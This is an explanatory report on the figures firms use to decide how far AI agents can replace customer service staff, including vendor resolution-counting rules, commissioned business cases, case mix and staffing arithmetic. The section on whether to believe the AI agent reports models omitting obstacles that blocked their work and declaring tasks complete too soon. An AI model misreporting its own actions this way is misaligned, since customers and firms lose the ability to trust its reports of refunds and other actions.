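# What firms measure when deciding AI can replace human staff, and what they miss

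## How firms decide that AI can take over customer service work

Large firms employ thousands of people to help customers with problems such as late parcels and double charges, some in their own offices and some through suppliers abroad. In the past few years, many of these firms have given part of the work to AI agents, programs built on language models that talk to customers and can act for them, for example by issuing a refund. To decide how many human staff they still need, managers usually look at a handful of figures, chiefly the cost of each problem solved, the time it takes and the rating the customer gives afterwards. Firms developed most of these figures to run teams of people, and they do not always mean the same thing when software does the answering.

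### How a support operation works

The unit of customer service work is the contact, which is one conversation with a customer by phone, chat or email. Most operations sort contacts into tiers. First-tier workers take whatever arrives, settle the routine contacts using scripts and help articles, and pass the rest to more experienced colleagues. The last tier is usually a small group of specialists, sometimes the engineers who built the product. Many firms also split contacts by subject. Aldor-Noiman, Feigin and Mandelbaum (2009), in *Workload forecasting for a call center*, studied an Israeli phone company with separate queues for private customers, business customers, technical problems and foreign languages, most of them with their own staff. Private customers made up nearly 30% of the calls and had their own team of 150 people.

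Many support workers are not employed by the firm whose customers they serve. Suppliers such as TP and TaskUs run call centres for many clients at once, often in countries with lower wages, and the clients pay by the hour or by the contact. Taobao, the main shopping site of the Chinese company Alibaba, had about 38,000 service workers in 2024. Those studied in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) were gig workers at home, paid per chat at a rate that rose or fell with a quality score.

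How many people an operation needs is mostly a matter of multiplication: the number of contacts a planner expects, times the average time each one takes. Suppose ten calls arrive every minute and each takes eight minutes. On average 80 support workers are then busy at any moment. Calls bunch up, though, so 80 people would leave customers waiting. As Aldor-Noiman and colleagues explain, a common rule adds a margin proportional to the square root of the workload:

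*staff = workload + β × √workload*

The manager picks β, typically between −1 and 2. Higher values shorten waits but leave staff less busy. Setting β to 1 raises the 80 to about 89. Planners repeat the calculation for every half-hour of the day. At the Israeli company, they did this each Thursday, using the previous six weeks of calls to forecast calls for the week that began ten days later.

In this calculation, an AI agent lowers the number of calls that reach people. If it takes half of them, the workload falls to 40 and the rule gives about 46 people (slightly more than half of 89, because a small team needs a proportionally larger margin). The planner's estimate of the AI agent's share of calls therefore directly affects how many people are scheduled. If the true share is lower, the reduced staff must take more calls than planned.

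### Why most of the evidence comes from customer service

Firms were already measuring customer service work. For each of the 680,676 chats that Wang and colleagues analysed, Alibaba's logs recorded the time of every message, the type of problem, any rating the customer gave, and whether the customer came back about the same problem. The average chat lasted 462 seconds, customers rated 17% of chats, and after 43% of chats the customer made contact again about the same issue within seven days.

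Few office jobs have records like those kept in customer service. Unlike the work of a lawyer or a product manager, customer service has an agreed unit of output and a price per unit, partly because firms have been buying it from suppliers for decades. A firm that already knows what an answered call costs can compare that cost with a software vendor's quote in an afternoon.

### From pilot to staffing

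Firms tend to decide in stages. A firm first pilots the AI agent on a narrow set of contacts, such as order tracking, where the answer is in a database and even the worst mistake does little harm. If the figures look good, the agent gets more types of contact and becomes the first to answer. It passes any contact it cannot resolve to a support worker (an escalation). The firm decides on staffing last, at least on paper.

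Alibaba ran a careful pilot from August 15 to August 31, 2024. It had 302 randomly chosen support workers supervise an AI agent on standardised chats, which made up less than a tenth of the total, while 345 others answered every chat themselves. On September 1 it gave the system to all its workers. It takes seven days to find out whether a customer has come back, so Alibaba could not have had complete figures on this for the final week's chats when the rollout began. It may have seen enough in the earlier weeks, or may have planned the date all along. Either way, the timetable suited measures that are available immediately, such as chat length, better than those that take a week.

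Firms often change their staffing without layoffs. Gibson's *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (2026) reports a survey of 275 service leaders by the research firm Gartner, in which 45% had a hiring freeze, 39% were moving support workers to other business units, and 20% used forced reductions. In an earlier survey, Gartner (2026) found that 63% were letting frontline numbers shrink gradually as people left. Gartner (2025) found that 55% of leaders had stable staffing while serving more customers, so their firms saved by not hiring more people. Some firms have cut staff more directly. Salesforce, which sells AI agents, went from about 9,000 support staff to about 5,000, and its chief executive, Marc Benioff, credited AI agents, according to the trade publication Customer Experience Dive.

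When a firm outsources customer service, it can buy fewer hours from its supplier, and the lost jobs then appear in the supplier's headcount. Suppliers are planning for this. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (Revelio Labs, October 2026) reports that the chief executive of TaskUs, one such supplier, has said AI agents could cut support costs by 25 to 50%. It also puts worldwide call-centre employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. AI probably doesn't account for all of that decline, but a survey that asks client firms about their own headcount will miss the jobs lost at suppliers.

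The stages do not always come in order. Emily Potosky, an analyst at Gartner (2026), said service organisations were cutting support staff "to fund AI", not because AI was ready to take over. If she is right about even a fair number of firms, those firms decided to cut staff first and used performance figures to justify the decision afterwards.

### The scorecard and who fills it in

Six figures do most of the work, and they come from different desks.

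| Figure | What it is | Who usually supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Containment rate, or deflection rate | The share of contacts that end without reaching a person | The vendor of the AI agent |
| Resolutions | The number of contacts that the vendor counts as solved, often including assumed resolutions, where the customer left without asking for more help | The vendor |
| Cost per resolution | Spending on a channel divided by the number of contacts counted as resolved there | Finance, using the vendor's count |
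| Handle time | The average time spent on one contact | Operations, from phone and chat logs |
| Customer satisfaction score (CSAT) | The average rating, or the share of good ratings, that customers give after a contact | Operations, from a short survey |
| Repeat contact rate | The share of contacts followed by another about the same issue within a set time, often seven days | Operations, if anyone tracks it |

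The finance team may then convert the contacts into full-time equivalents, the number of full-time staff needed to handle them. The payments company Klarna used this unit in 2024 when it said its chatbot did the work of about 700 people.

When a finance team calculates cost per resolution, it knows the total cost but has to take the number of resolutions on trust. Some vendors charge for each resolution, so their count is both the evidence that the product works and the basis of the invoice. The rules for counting resolutions also differ between vendors.

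From these figures comes the standard savings formula:

*saving = contacts resolved by the AI agent × (cost of a contact handled by a person − cost of an AI resolution)*

Many business cases split it in two, with the full cost of the avoided human contacts under benefits and the vendor's fees under costs.

### A real business case

Zendesk sells customer service software, including AI agents. It paid the consulting arm of the research firm Forrester to estimate what a customer could gain from buying its products. *The Total Economic Impact™ Of Zendesk* (2025) is based on interviews with eight managers at seven organisations. Forrester used their answers to build one imaginary "composite" firm with $1.5 billion in yearly revenue, 225 support workers in the United States and 3 million customer inquiries a year.

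Forrester's composite company has 225 support workers, who spend 80% of their paid time on inquiries. At ten minutes per inquiry, each worker can handle 9,984 a year and all 225 can handle about 2.25 million. The company therefore starts with too few staff to handle about 750,000 of its yearly inquiries. Support workers cost $34 an hour including overheads, so ten minutes of their time costs close to the $5.61 that Forrester assigns to each inquiry.

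Forrester assumes that the AI agent resolves 10% of the remaining inquiries in the first year, 20% in the second and 30% in the third. The first year's 255,638 resolutions, at $5.61 each, are worth $1.43 million, which Forrester reduces by 10% for risk to $1.29 million. The risk-adjusted value rises to $4.17 million by the third year. After discounting, the three-year total for the composite is $6.5 million.

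The AI agent's resolutions account for only about a fifth of the $30.9 million in total benefits. The largest item, $10.3 million, comes from customers who no longer need to ask for help because the help pages and the product have improved. Forrester values half of those avoided inquiries at overtime rates. Shorter handle times add $6.6 million, and lower staff turnover and faster training add another $3.2 million. Costs total $7.7 million, mostly for subscriptions, then for training, installation and upkeep, and some staff time for studying the data. The headline return on investment is therefore 301%. Without the AI agent's resolutions, the benefits would still be more than three times the costs, so the 301% figure is little evidence of whether software can replace people.

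Without Zendesk, Forrester expects the composite company to need 225 support workers in the first year, 248 in the second and 273 in the third to keep up with sales growth of 10% a year. With Zendesk, it expects the company to need 184, then 159, then 135. Turnover in this kind of work is so high (65% a year at the composite before Zendesk, about 33% after) that more people leave each year than the plan removes, so a firm on this path could halve its expected team without dismissing anyone.

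The calculation puts no dollar value on what customers get out of automation. Forrester lists better satisfaction scores among the benefits it did not quantify, although managers reported gains, in one case from 76 to 80. The cost tables also leave out wrong answers and customers who give up. One retail manager told Forrester that some customers still want to speak to a person after the software has resolved their question about an order, but the formula does not subtract the support worker's time. The 10% reduction for risk does not clearly cover that time, since the risks Forrester names concern how widely a firm uses automation and what its inquiries cost before. Not every firm had the data to fill these gaps. A vice president at an online retailer recalled that before Zendesk, the company knew its handle times but had very little idea how often customers had to come back, or whether they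 had given up.

Forrester discloses that Zendesk commissioned the study, supplied the names of the customers to interview, and reviewed the draft. Zendesk did not sit in on the interviews, and Forrester kept editorial control. Forrester also advises readers to put in their own estimates. The 10, 20 and 30% come from interviews with customers Zendesk put forward, and a buyer most needs to know those percentages for their own firm. This doesn't make the arithmetic wrong.

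Salesforce commissioned a similar study of its own AI agent product a few months later, Forrester's *The Total Economic Impact™ Of Agentforce For Customer Service* (2025). Its composite company handles 500,000 cases a year, each taking eight minutes of a support worker who costs $23 an hour, or about $3.07 a case. The AI agent deflects a quarter of them, or 125,000 cases, in the first year, for a calculated saving of $383,333 before a 15% reduction for risk. Forrester again leaves customer experience out of the calculation.

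### The invented firm

A simpler example, with an invented firm and illustrative numbers, shows how the formula works. The firm receives 100,000 contacts a month, and each takes a support worker 8 minutes on average. At 75 cents a minute, a contact costs $6 and the whole operation costs $600,000 a month. The rate is plausible because it equals $45 an hour, close to the $42.50 that Forrester's composite firm for Zendesk pays for each hour a support worker actually spends on inquiries.

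The firm then buys an AI agent. The vendor credits it with resolving 60,000 of the 100,000 contacts and charges $1 for each. Support workers take the other 40,000 at the old average of $6. The scorecard now reads:

| | Contacts | Cost of each | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent | 60,000 | $1 | $60,000 |
| Support workers | 40,000 | $6 | $240,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | $3 on average | $300,000 |

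The savings formula gives the same result. If each of the 60,000 resolutions costs $5 less than it would have with a person, the firm saves $300,000 a month, half of the old bill. The obvious next step for a finance director with this table is to cut next year's support budget from $7.2 million to $3.6 million.

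## What counts as a resolved case

The vendor counted the 60,000 resolutions on the invented firm's scorecard, and the $300,000 saving depends on that count. A vendor can rarely observe whether a customer's problem has gone away, so it uses its own rules to count resolutions from the transcript and how long the customer stays silent afterwards. Intercom, which sells an AI agent named Fin, and Zendesk both publish their rules in enough detail to follow step by step.

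### Fin

Firms that use Intercom's Fin to serve their customers pay 99 cents for each "outcome". The basic outcome is a resolution, and Fin's pricing page defines two kinds. Both require Fin to have given an actual answer, not just replied to a greeting. If the customer then writes something like "Ok thanks", Intercom records a confirmed resolution. After 24 hours without a reply, it records an assumed resolution and charges the same 99 cents, even if the customer left because the answer frustrated them. Intercom acknowledges this and advises clients to write rules that pass frustrated customers to a person sooner.

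Intercom charges nothing if the customer asks for a person, if Fin detects frustration and escalates, or if Fin's last message was a clarifying question that the customer never answered. It charges once per conversation, however many questions Fin answers, and removes the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, even in another billing period.

Other rules work against the client. Sher writes in *Fin AI Agent outcomes* that a conversation still counts as resolved if a support worker joins it after Fin has answered, as long as the customer has not asked for more help. A conversation can count as resolved even when the customer has asked for a person. Some clients set Fin to collect information before it passes a customer on, and if the customer stops replying at that stage, Intercom records a resolution and charges for it.

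In March 2026, Intercom also began charging for some contacts that end with a person. A client can write a "Procedure", a list of steps for Fin to carry out, and make a handover to staff the last step. Intercom charges 99 cents when Fin completes the Procedure. Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) gives transaction disputes and subscription changes as typical cases, where Fin gathers the facts and a support worker confirms the decision. That can be worth 99 cents, but the client still pays for the support worker's time. Intercom leaves these handovers out of Fin's resolution rate but includes them on the invoice, alongside a $9.99 charge for each sales prospect that Fin qualifies. A finance team that counts billed outcomes as avoided human contacts will therefore get too high a figure.

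Intercom reports an average resolution rate of 67% across more than 7,000 client teams. Its definition includes both confirmed and assumed resolutions. The confirmed rate alone may be much lower. In early 2025, one client on Intercom's forum was pleased to have raised its confirmed rate from 15% to almost 30%.

### Zendesk

Zendesk waits longer, according to its description of the rules it introduced on May 18, 2026. Once the AI agent has answered the customer and 72 hours have passed without any follow-up, a language model reads the transcript and assesses whether the conversation satisfactorily resolved the request. If it did, Zendesk records a "verified resolution" and charges for it. Zendesk doesn't charge for "contained resolutions", which fail that check, or for "assisted escalations", which a support worker had to finish.

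Zendesk (2026) describes the judge as a dedicated evaluation model, separate from the AI agent that held the conversation. Its evaluation is a stricter test than 24 hours without a reply from the customer, and it should catch an answer that sidesteps the question. But the evaluation is based only on the transcript. If the AI agent promised a refund within five days, the transcript doesn't show whether the refund arrived.

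The same change raised the success rate that clients see. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) gives the formula for the automated resolution rate before and after:

*before: verified ÷ all conversations*

*after: (contained + verified) ÷ all conversations*

Suppose a client has 1,000 conversations, of which 400 are verified, 200 contained, 300 escalated and 100 only small talk or system messages. Its resolution rate is 40% under the old formula and 60% under the new one, though the AI agent gave the same answers. Zendesk warned clients that the figure might rise, shows the two kinds of resolution separately, and still bills only for the verified ones. It also reclassified up to two years of past conversations, so a manager who had put 40% in a business case could later look up the same month and find 60%.

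The new rate includes conversations that Zendesk's model classified as unresolved. In April 2026, a month before the change, Zendesk's head of AI product marketing wrote in a company article that "Resolution isn't deflection", and criticised other vendors for counting cases such as a customer who reports a double charge, receives the reply "Let me look into that", and stops replying until the chat times out.

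### One conversation under four rules

The containment rate counts cases in which no employee took part. Resolution rates also depend on what the customer wrote or didn't write. The repeat contact rate measures whether the customer got in touch again. Containment ignores later contact, and the vendors' resolution counts only partly account for it. Intercom's does so if the customer returns to the same conversation, and Zendesk's if the customer follows up within 72 hours.

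An invented example shows how much the results can differ. On Monday, a customer tells a shop's AI agent in a chat that they have been charged twice. The agent replies that duplicate charges usually disappear within three working days, and the customer closes the chat. On Friday the second charge is still there, so the customer phones, and a support worker refunds it.

| Rule | When the result is known | Result for Monday's chat |
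|---|---|---|
| Containment rate | Monday, when the chat ends | Contained |
| Fin | Tuesday at 10 a.m. | Assumed resolution, 99 cents |
| Zendesk | Thursday, after 10 a.m. | Verified and billed if the model accepts the reply as an answer, otherwise contained and free; part of the automated resolution rate either way |
| Repeat contact rate, seven days | Friday, when the customer phones | Followed by another contact about the same issue |

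Small changes would alter the Fin result. Intercom would have removed the charge if the customer had typed "it's still there" into the old chat. The customer phoned instead, and Intercom's published rule covers only a return to the same conversation. Intercom would also have charged nothing if the AI agent had finished by asking which order the customer meant and the customer had then left, though the customer would have been no better or worse off.

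The repeat contact rate comes closest to measuring what happened here, but it has faults. To connect a phone call to an earlier chat, the firm has to recognise the customer and the issue across two systems. The rate also doesn't distinguish customers who give up for good from those who got what they needed. Some people make contact again for harmless reasons, and repeat contacts are common anyway, as Alibaba's rate of 43% shows. A firm therefore needs its own rate for comparable contacts handled by support workers before it can judge the AI agent's.

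### What clients objected to

Clients of both vendors have complained on the vendors' own forums that the vendors count too many cases as resolved. The most detailed complaint about Fin is *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design* (bosbeest, 2025), from a client whose company makes photo equipment for theme parks and museums, where a broken machine leaves annoyed visitors queuing. When Fin gave a customer useless instructions, staff stepped in at once with the right ones. Intercom still counted these conversations as resolved by Fin, because the customer had never asked for a person. During a server outage, staff answered everyone who wrote in, and the client paid about a dollar for each conversation.

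By the client's account, Intercom designed the rule to stop clients from cheating by waiting for Fin to answer correctly and then adding a line from a support worker to avoid the fee. Intercom's engineers first suggested better help articles and then, for outages, a banner or switching Fin off. One of them eventually agreed that having a support worker step in was good judgment and that Intercom shouldn't penalise it. At an event on May 21, 2025, Intercom announced that it would no longer bill a conversation if a support worker replied after Fin. Within about two weeks it withdrew the announcement, calling it a mistake. The current rule still counts these conversations.

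*Fin's flawed resolution assumption* (bosbeest, 2025) describes how the same client then went through four weeks of records. Fin had taken part in 40 conversations, and Intercom had marked 16 of them as resolved, a rate of 40%. The client found that Fin had not solved the problem in 9 of the 16. That leaves 7 resolved conversations out of 40, or 17.5% (the post gives 12.5%, which looks like an error).

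The Zendesk complaints mostly concern an older feature that replied to emails with links to help articles. In a thread that began as Zendesk's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!* (2024), one client reported testing it on about 100 real requests and finding that around 30% were not in fact resolved automatically. The client traced the error to its own backlog. A customer would write on Thursday morning, click on a suggested article, find it unhelpful and wait for a person. The support team, in its busy season, would reply on Monday. By then 72 hours had passed without a message, so Zendesk had already counted a resolution. Under that rule, slow replies from a firm's staff increased the number of resolutions credited to its AI agent.

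Zendesk replied that firms settle more than 90% of requests within 72 hours, and promised to look into it. In July 2025 another client described an article telling customers that staff had to change a setting for them. When customers clicked "Yes" to confirm that the article had answered their question, Zendesk counted an automated resolution. Zendesk called this "expected behavior" and recommended its newer email product, which adds the check by a language model. In 2024 someone complained on Zendesk's help site that a message saying the office was closed, with a link to a form, also counted.

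People who post on a complaints thread are not a fair sample, and 16 conversations at one unusual company are weak evidence about the average. The threads are better evidence of how false resolutions arise, and in several cases the vendor confirmed that the system was working as designed. A later commenter in bosbeest's thread advised clients to export a month of conversations and look for those marked as resolved in which a support worker replied after Fin's last answer. The commenter disclosed having built a tool for this. Checking has since become easier, because Fin's dashboard now lists the conversations behind each charge, and Zendesk added a similar table to its usage dashboard in 2026.

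### When the count is also the invoice

Economists have a standard model of what happens when an employer pays for the part of a job that is easy to measure. In Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, a homeowner hires a contractor, who divides effort between two things. One is care, such as courtesy and attention to detail, which the homeowner cannot measure. The other is speed, which shows up in the finishing date. The contractor's pay is

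*pay = α × measured speed + β*

where β is a fixed fee and α is the size of the bonus. Two assumptions do most of the work. The contractor minds only the total amount of effort and is content to put in a certain amount without any bonus. And a job done with no care at all is worthless to the homeowner.

If α is above zero, the contractor can raise the pay by moving an hour from care to speed, with no extra effort. The contractor therefore moves every hour, care falls to zero, and the homeowner gets a worthless job on time. If α is zero, the contractor has no reason to favour either and will divide the hours as the homeowner asks. The best bonus is therefore zero, even though it is easy to measure whether the job is on time. This result holds even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk, whereas economists usually explain weak bonuses by workers' dislike of risky pay.

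A milder version has the same logic without the all-or-nothing ending. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply it to teachers whose pay depends on test scores. When the employer can measure one task exactly and the other not at all, the best bonus is

*α = B₁ − B₂ × s*

B₁ is what an extra unit of effort on the measured task is worth to the employer, B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task, and s is the amount of unmeasured effort lost for each extra unit of measured effort. If B₁ is $1, B₂ is $1.50 and s is one half, the best bonus is 25 cents. A larger bonus would lead to too much test preparation, given the teaching lost.

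A vendor that charges per resolution is in the contractor's position. It is measured on whether conversations end quietly after an answer, but not on whether the problem gets solved, which includes noticing when a customer needs a person. Better answers serve both goals and are surely the main way that vendors raise their resolution rates. But a vendor could also raise its count by making a person harder to reach, or by ending on a vague answer when asking a question would have been more honest. In May 2025, bosbeest reported hearing from Intercom's support staff that the company was phasing out the buttons that let customers say "That helped" or ask for a human. Nothing in the thread suggests that billing was the reason, and customers can still type the request. But Intercom designs the screen customers use and also earns money when they leave quietly.

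The distortion also affects the client's staff. The cheapest option for bosbeest's team was to watch a stressed customer follow the wrong instructions until the customer asked for a person.

Paying by outcome still makes sense, mainly because the alternatives are worse. A vendor that charges per message earns more when a conversation drags on, and one that charges a flat subscription earns the same whether its AI agent works or not. Intercom argues that its revenue now depends on Fin's performance, and that a price per resolution is easy to compare with the cost of a support worker. Forrester's *Zendesk Relate 2026 Showed Why Agentic Customer Service Starts With Knowledge* also says that paying for verified resolutions aligns the vendor's business model with its clients' results.

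Holmstrom and Milgrom's 1991 model does not rule out such contracts. They point out that manufacturers who pay by the piece often monitor quality closely, and the argument against a bonus weakens as the unmeasured task becomes measurable. Intercom's deduction for returning customers and Zendesk's second model are both attempts to monitor quality, but the vendor does the monitoring. At the prices clients quoted on Zendesk's forum in August 2025, Zendesk charged $1.50 to $2 for each case its model judged resolved beyond the free allowance. Zendesk may well run that model fairly, since a client who catches it cheating can leave. But clients can only catch what they check, so paying by outcome makes most sense for firms that also count repeat contacts from their own records.

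### Whether to believe the AI agent

Much of this assumes that the transcript accurately records what the AI agent did. That was a safe assumption when chatbots only quoted help articles. AI agents now issue refunds and cancel orders, and the customer, the client and the vendor's second model may all be relying on the same sentence, such as "I've refunded the second charge," as evidence that the action took place.

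In November 2026 OpenAI released two models that, according to its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers also complained of models declaring tasks complete too soon, though OpenAI believes some of those testers missed last-minute improvements.

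A missing file differs from a failed refund, and these results don't give an error rate for customer service. They do show that a newer model can behave better overall and still report its own work less completely. If a payment system rejects a refund and the AI agent doesn't mention it, the transcript reads like a success. A second model that sees only the transcript can't detect the failure, however strict it is.

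OpenAI found that extra instructions in its coding product, Codex, substantially reduced the omissions, so careful instructions would probably help a customer service agent too. For actions such as refunds, cancelled orders and address changes, the firm's own records are a better check than any transcript, and a firm can count a case as resolved only once the matching entry exists. When the AI agent only gave advice, there is no such entry to check, so the firm needs to look at repeat contacts.

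### The invented firm, corrected

Suppose the invented firm reviews the 60,000 contacts that its vendor counted as resolved and finds that 45,000 customers had their problem solved. Another 9,000 gave up without getting help. The remaining 6,000 came back by phone or in a new chat, so the vendor kept its fee for them, and the firm also paid the usual $6 for a support worker to deal with each one.

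The firm paid $1 for each of 60,000 counted resolutions, but only 45,000 were real, so it paid about $1.33 per real resolution. The returning customers added $36,000 to its costs.

| | Contacts | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's fee | 60,000 counted as resolved | $60,000 |
| Support workers, contacts the AI agent did not resolve | 40,000 | $240,000 |
| Support workers, customers who came back | 6,000 | $36,000 |
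| Total | | $336,000 |

The monthly saving falls modestly, from $300,000 to $264,000, and a finance director might reasonably go ahead on these figures. They should still worry that support workers now have 46,000 contacts to handle, 15% more than the 40,000 in the plan, so a team cut to fit the plan will fall behind. The table also leaves out any cost for the 9,000 customers who gave up. Helping them would have taken $54,000 of support workers' time, so about a fifth of the remaining saving comes from leaving customers without help.

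## Handle time and the cases left to people

The invented firm's corrected table still uses a cost of $6 for every contact that a support worker answers. That was the average cost when people answered every contact, at an average of eight minutes each. Once software handles some contacts, the average cost of the rest can change a great deal, and the standard savings formula doesn't account for this.

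### How firms measure handle time

For a phone call, handle time usually covers the conversation, any time on hold, and the work the support worker does after hanging up, such as writing notes or ordering a replacement. The firm adds up those minutes and divides by the number of calls. A high average can mean that support workers are getting harder calls, and a low one can mean that they feel pressure to rush, according to Webex's *What is average handling time (AHT)?*, a guide for call-centre managers.

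Chats are harder to measure, because a support worker can serve several customers at once. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative AI in Action* that the average chat they studied at Alibaba lasted 466 seconds, but the support worker was active in it for only 285 and spent the rest on other customers. A firm that counted all 466 seconds as staff time would overstate the average work per chat by 64%.

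### From minutes to people

The usual way to turn contacts into people is

*full-time equivalents = contacts × handle time ÷ minutes a full-time worker spends on contacts*

Klarna's 700 is a well-known figure of this kind, and the company had raised it to 853 by November 2025, according to GPA's *Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025). Bank of America's leaders told investors that its virtual assistant, Erica, does the work of 11,000 people, according to American Banker's *How Bank of America's Erica does the work of 11,000 people*. Erica matches questions to prepared answers without a large language model, but converting its work into a number of employees raises the same problems as it does for an AI agent.

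Erica has two million interactions a day, or about 180 for each of the 11,000 people. A support worker who spends 80% of an eight-hour day on eight-minute contacts gets through 48. If the bank had counted every interaction as an ordinary call, it would have claimed about 42,000 people, so it must have discounted heavily, but the article doesn't explain how. The article reports that about 60% of the time customers just open Erica's home page, which shows things like a rise in their monthly spending. Few of them would have phoned the bank to ask about that.

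The bank has better evidence from its own offices, where a version of Erica answers employees' questions about computers and human resources. Calls to the internal help desk fell by 55%, and the bank credits the software. A drop in calls reaching people is much closer to what a planner needs to know. But employees mostly ask Erica about problems that are probably quick to fix, such as Wi-Fi and locked devices, so the help desk's work may have fallen by less than 55%.

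Converting contacts handled by AI into jobs saved assumes that each contact would otherwise have reached a person and taken the average time. It also assumes that freed hours add up to whole jobs. In *The Last Human Gate*, a paper on automating companies' internal approval reviews, Canale (2026) explains that this last assumption requires interchangeable workers, no minimum level of cover, and a firm that actually staffs for the lowest cost. A night shift, for example, may need two people however few customers call.

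Bank of America's technology chief, Hari Gopalkrishnan, said in American Banker's *'Revenue opportunities everywhere'* that every second of handle time has a dollar value, so a tool that shortens each call by 30 seconds saves money on every call. Shorter calls lower the wage bill only if the bank then schedules fewer hours. Otherwise, support workers get slightly longer pauses between calls, which may be good for them.

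### When the AI agent gets the easy cases

Firms usually give AI agents the easiest contacts first. The firm's average handle time would be the right figure to use if the agents took a random sample of contacts instead. The case mix of a person or an AI agent is the proportion of easy and hard cases they receive.

Suppose that 60% of the invented firm's contacts are simple, such as a question about a parcel, and take a support worker 4 minutes each. The other 40% are hard, such as a disputed refund, and take 14 minutes each. The average is still 8 minutes, so the earlier tables would not have shown the difference.

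| | Contacts a month | Minutes each | Total minutes | Cost of each | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 60,000 | 4 | 240,000 | $3.00 | $180,000 |
| Hard | 40,000 | 14 | 560,000 | $10.50 | $420,000 |
| All | 100,000 | 8 | 800,000 | $6.00 | $600,000 |

The AI agent handles all the simple contacts. The number reaching staff falls by 60%, but staff time per 100 original contacts falls by only 30%, from 800 minutes to 560. The remaining 40,000 contacts a month cost $10.50 each in support workers' pay, or $420,000 in total, compared with the $240,000 on the firm's scorecard.

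The savings formula counts $6 saved for each contact the AI agent handles, but those contacts would have cost only $3 each if people had handled them. Forrester's study for Zendesk also valued every AI resolution at $5.61, the cost of an average inquiry, which is right only if people would have spent as long on the AI agent's cases as on the rest.

The same error inflates the headcount claim. If a full-time support worker spends 8,000 minutes a month on contacts, close to the 8,320 that Forrester's figures imply, the firm began with work for 100 people. Multiplying the AI agent's 60,000 contacts by the average of eight minutes suggests that it does the work of 60 of them. At four minutes each, the figure is 30.

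Comparisons of speed go wrong for the same reason. Suppose the AI agent takes five minutes on a simple contact that a person handled in four. It still looks almost three times as fast as the support workers, who average 14 minutes on the hard contacts left to them. Fortune (2024) reported a similar comparison from Klarna, two minutes for a conversation against 11 before. Without the case mix, nobody outside the company can tell how much of that gap comes from the AI being faster. An analyst named Lau pointed out in American Banker's *'The data has to be perfect'* that a bot's inaccurate reply still shows up as a productivity gain if it is fast.

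The length of an AI agent's calls has little effect on the budget. Janet Vito, a marketing executive at Cyara, said in an article by Informa Connect that software can take on more calls almost without limit, so a five-minute call costs little more than a three-minute one. A client that pays per resolution pays the same for either.

A fair comparison uses similar contacts for the AI agent and for people. Wang and colleagues took the chats that Alibaba's AI agent finished without a support worker taking over, and matched each one with a chat that a person had handled from start to finish, using twelve characteristics of the chat, the customer and the worker. The AI agent's chats were about 48% shorter. (The paper gives 64.6%, but that is the coefficient on the logarithm of chat length, not the percentage change.) Customers rated them 0.858 points lower on a five-point scale. Some of the difference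 in length may still come from easier cases, because chats that proved difficult for the AI agent had already gone to a person, while the matched group kept its difficult chats.

### How much work stays behind

Canale gives a general version of the calculation. Leaving out checking and upkeep, it comes to this:

*share of work left = share of cases left × (their usual time ÷ the average time) × change in their time*

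If people keep 20% of cases and those cases usually take twice the average time, people keep 40% of the work. If each of those cases then takes 50% longer than before, the remaining work rises to 60% of the original total. At the invented firm, people keep 40% × 14/8, or 70%, of the work. That would rise to 84% if the cases left to them took a fifth longer than before, perhaps because customers arrive annoyed after talking to software.

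Canale's full formula adds the time people spend checking the software's work, correcting its mistakes and maintaining it. In one illustration, an organisation with enough work for 140 full-time people passes 23% of cases to staff. It then needs the equivalent of 44, 85, 89 or 169 people, depending on assumptions about checking, correction and maintenance and about how long the remaining cases take. The inputs are invented, so the results don't predict what a real organisation would need, but they show that the share of cases software handles isn't enough to determine staffing.

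Some of the new work that AI creates for staff is easy to overlook. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) simulated the redesign of a public-sector team, with software taking over just under a fifth of the team's hours. In the simulation, 92% of the freed time went to work that only people could do, mostly checking the software's output, handling cases it couldn't resolve and taking responsibility for decisions. Real managers might have accepted less checking, and the study notes that software may later do some of the checks.

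A firm can do the first part of Canale's calculation at little expense before buying anything. It can apply the AI agent's rules for choosing contacts to last year's records and add up the minutes support workers spent on those contacts. It will learn only later whether the remaining cases take longer than they used to.

Case mix also increases the savings from better AI agents. Once the simple contacts are gone, each further contact the AI agent resolves saves 14 minutes. Resolving 10,000 of these harder contacts a month would save 140,000 minutes, more than half the time saved on the first 60,000. A firm disappointed by its early savings might therefore reasonably expect more from a more capable product, provided it actually resolves the hard cases.

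### The invented firm, corrected again

We can add the new cost of hard contacts to the table from the previous correction, in which 6,000 of the AI agent's 60,000 customers came back.

| | Contacts | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's fee | 60,000 counted as resolved | $60,000 |
| Support workers, hard contacts | 40,000 | $420,000 |
| Support workers, customers who came back | 6,000 | $36,000 |
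| Total | | $516,000 |

The monthly saving is now $84,000, down from $264,000 after the first correction and $300,000 on the original scorecard. The returning customers had simple questions, but the table counts eight minutes for each because a support worker has to read the earlier chat and sometimes undo its advice. If four minutes were enough, the saving would be $102,000. But the 9,000 customers who gave up also had simple questions, and helping them would have cost $27,000, about a third of the $84,000.

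The AI agent's price also matters much more now. At $2 a resolution, which some Zendesk clients reported paying, the saving would shrink to $24,000.

Staffing changes less than the finance director expected. The firm needs about 76 full-time support workers for the hard contacts and the returning customers, compared with the 40 calculated from the original scorecard's 40,000 contacts of eight minutes each. If the firm had already cut to 40, it would have just over half the people it needed.

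### The people who stay

After the change, handle time for the invented firm's support workers rises from eight minutes to about 13, counting both the hard contacts and the returning customers. Nobody is working more slowly, but a manager who compares this year's report with last year's may think so. Longer handle times can also reduce workers' pay. At the American software company in the best-known study of AI assistance, managers estimated that bonuses tied to targets such as chats per hour made up 20 to 40% of a typical support worker's pay. Workers paid this way would earn less if software took their quick chats and the targets stayed the same. Alibaba avoided part of this problem in its trial by paying support workers for the chats its AI agent handled under their supervision.

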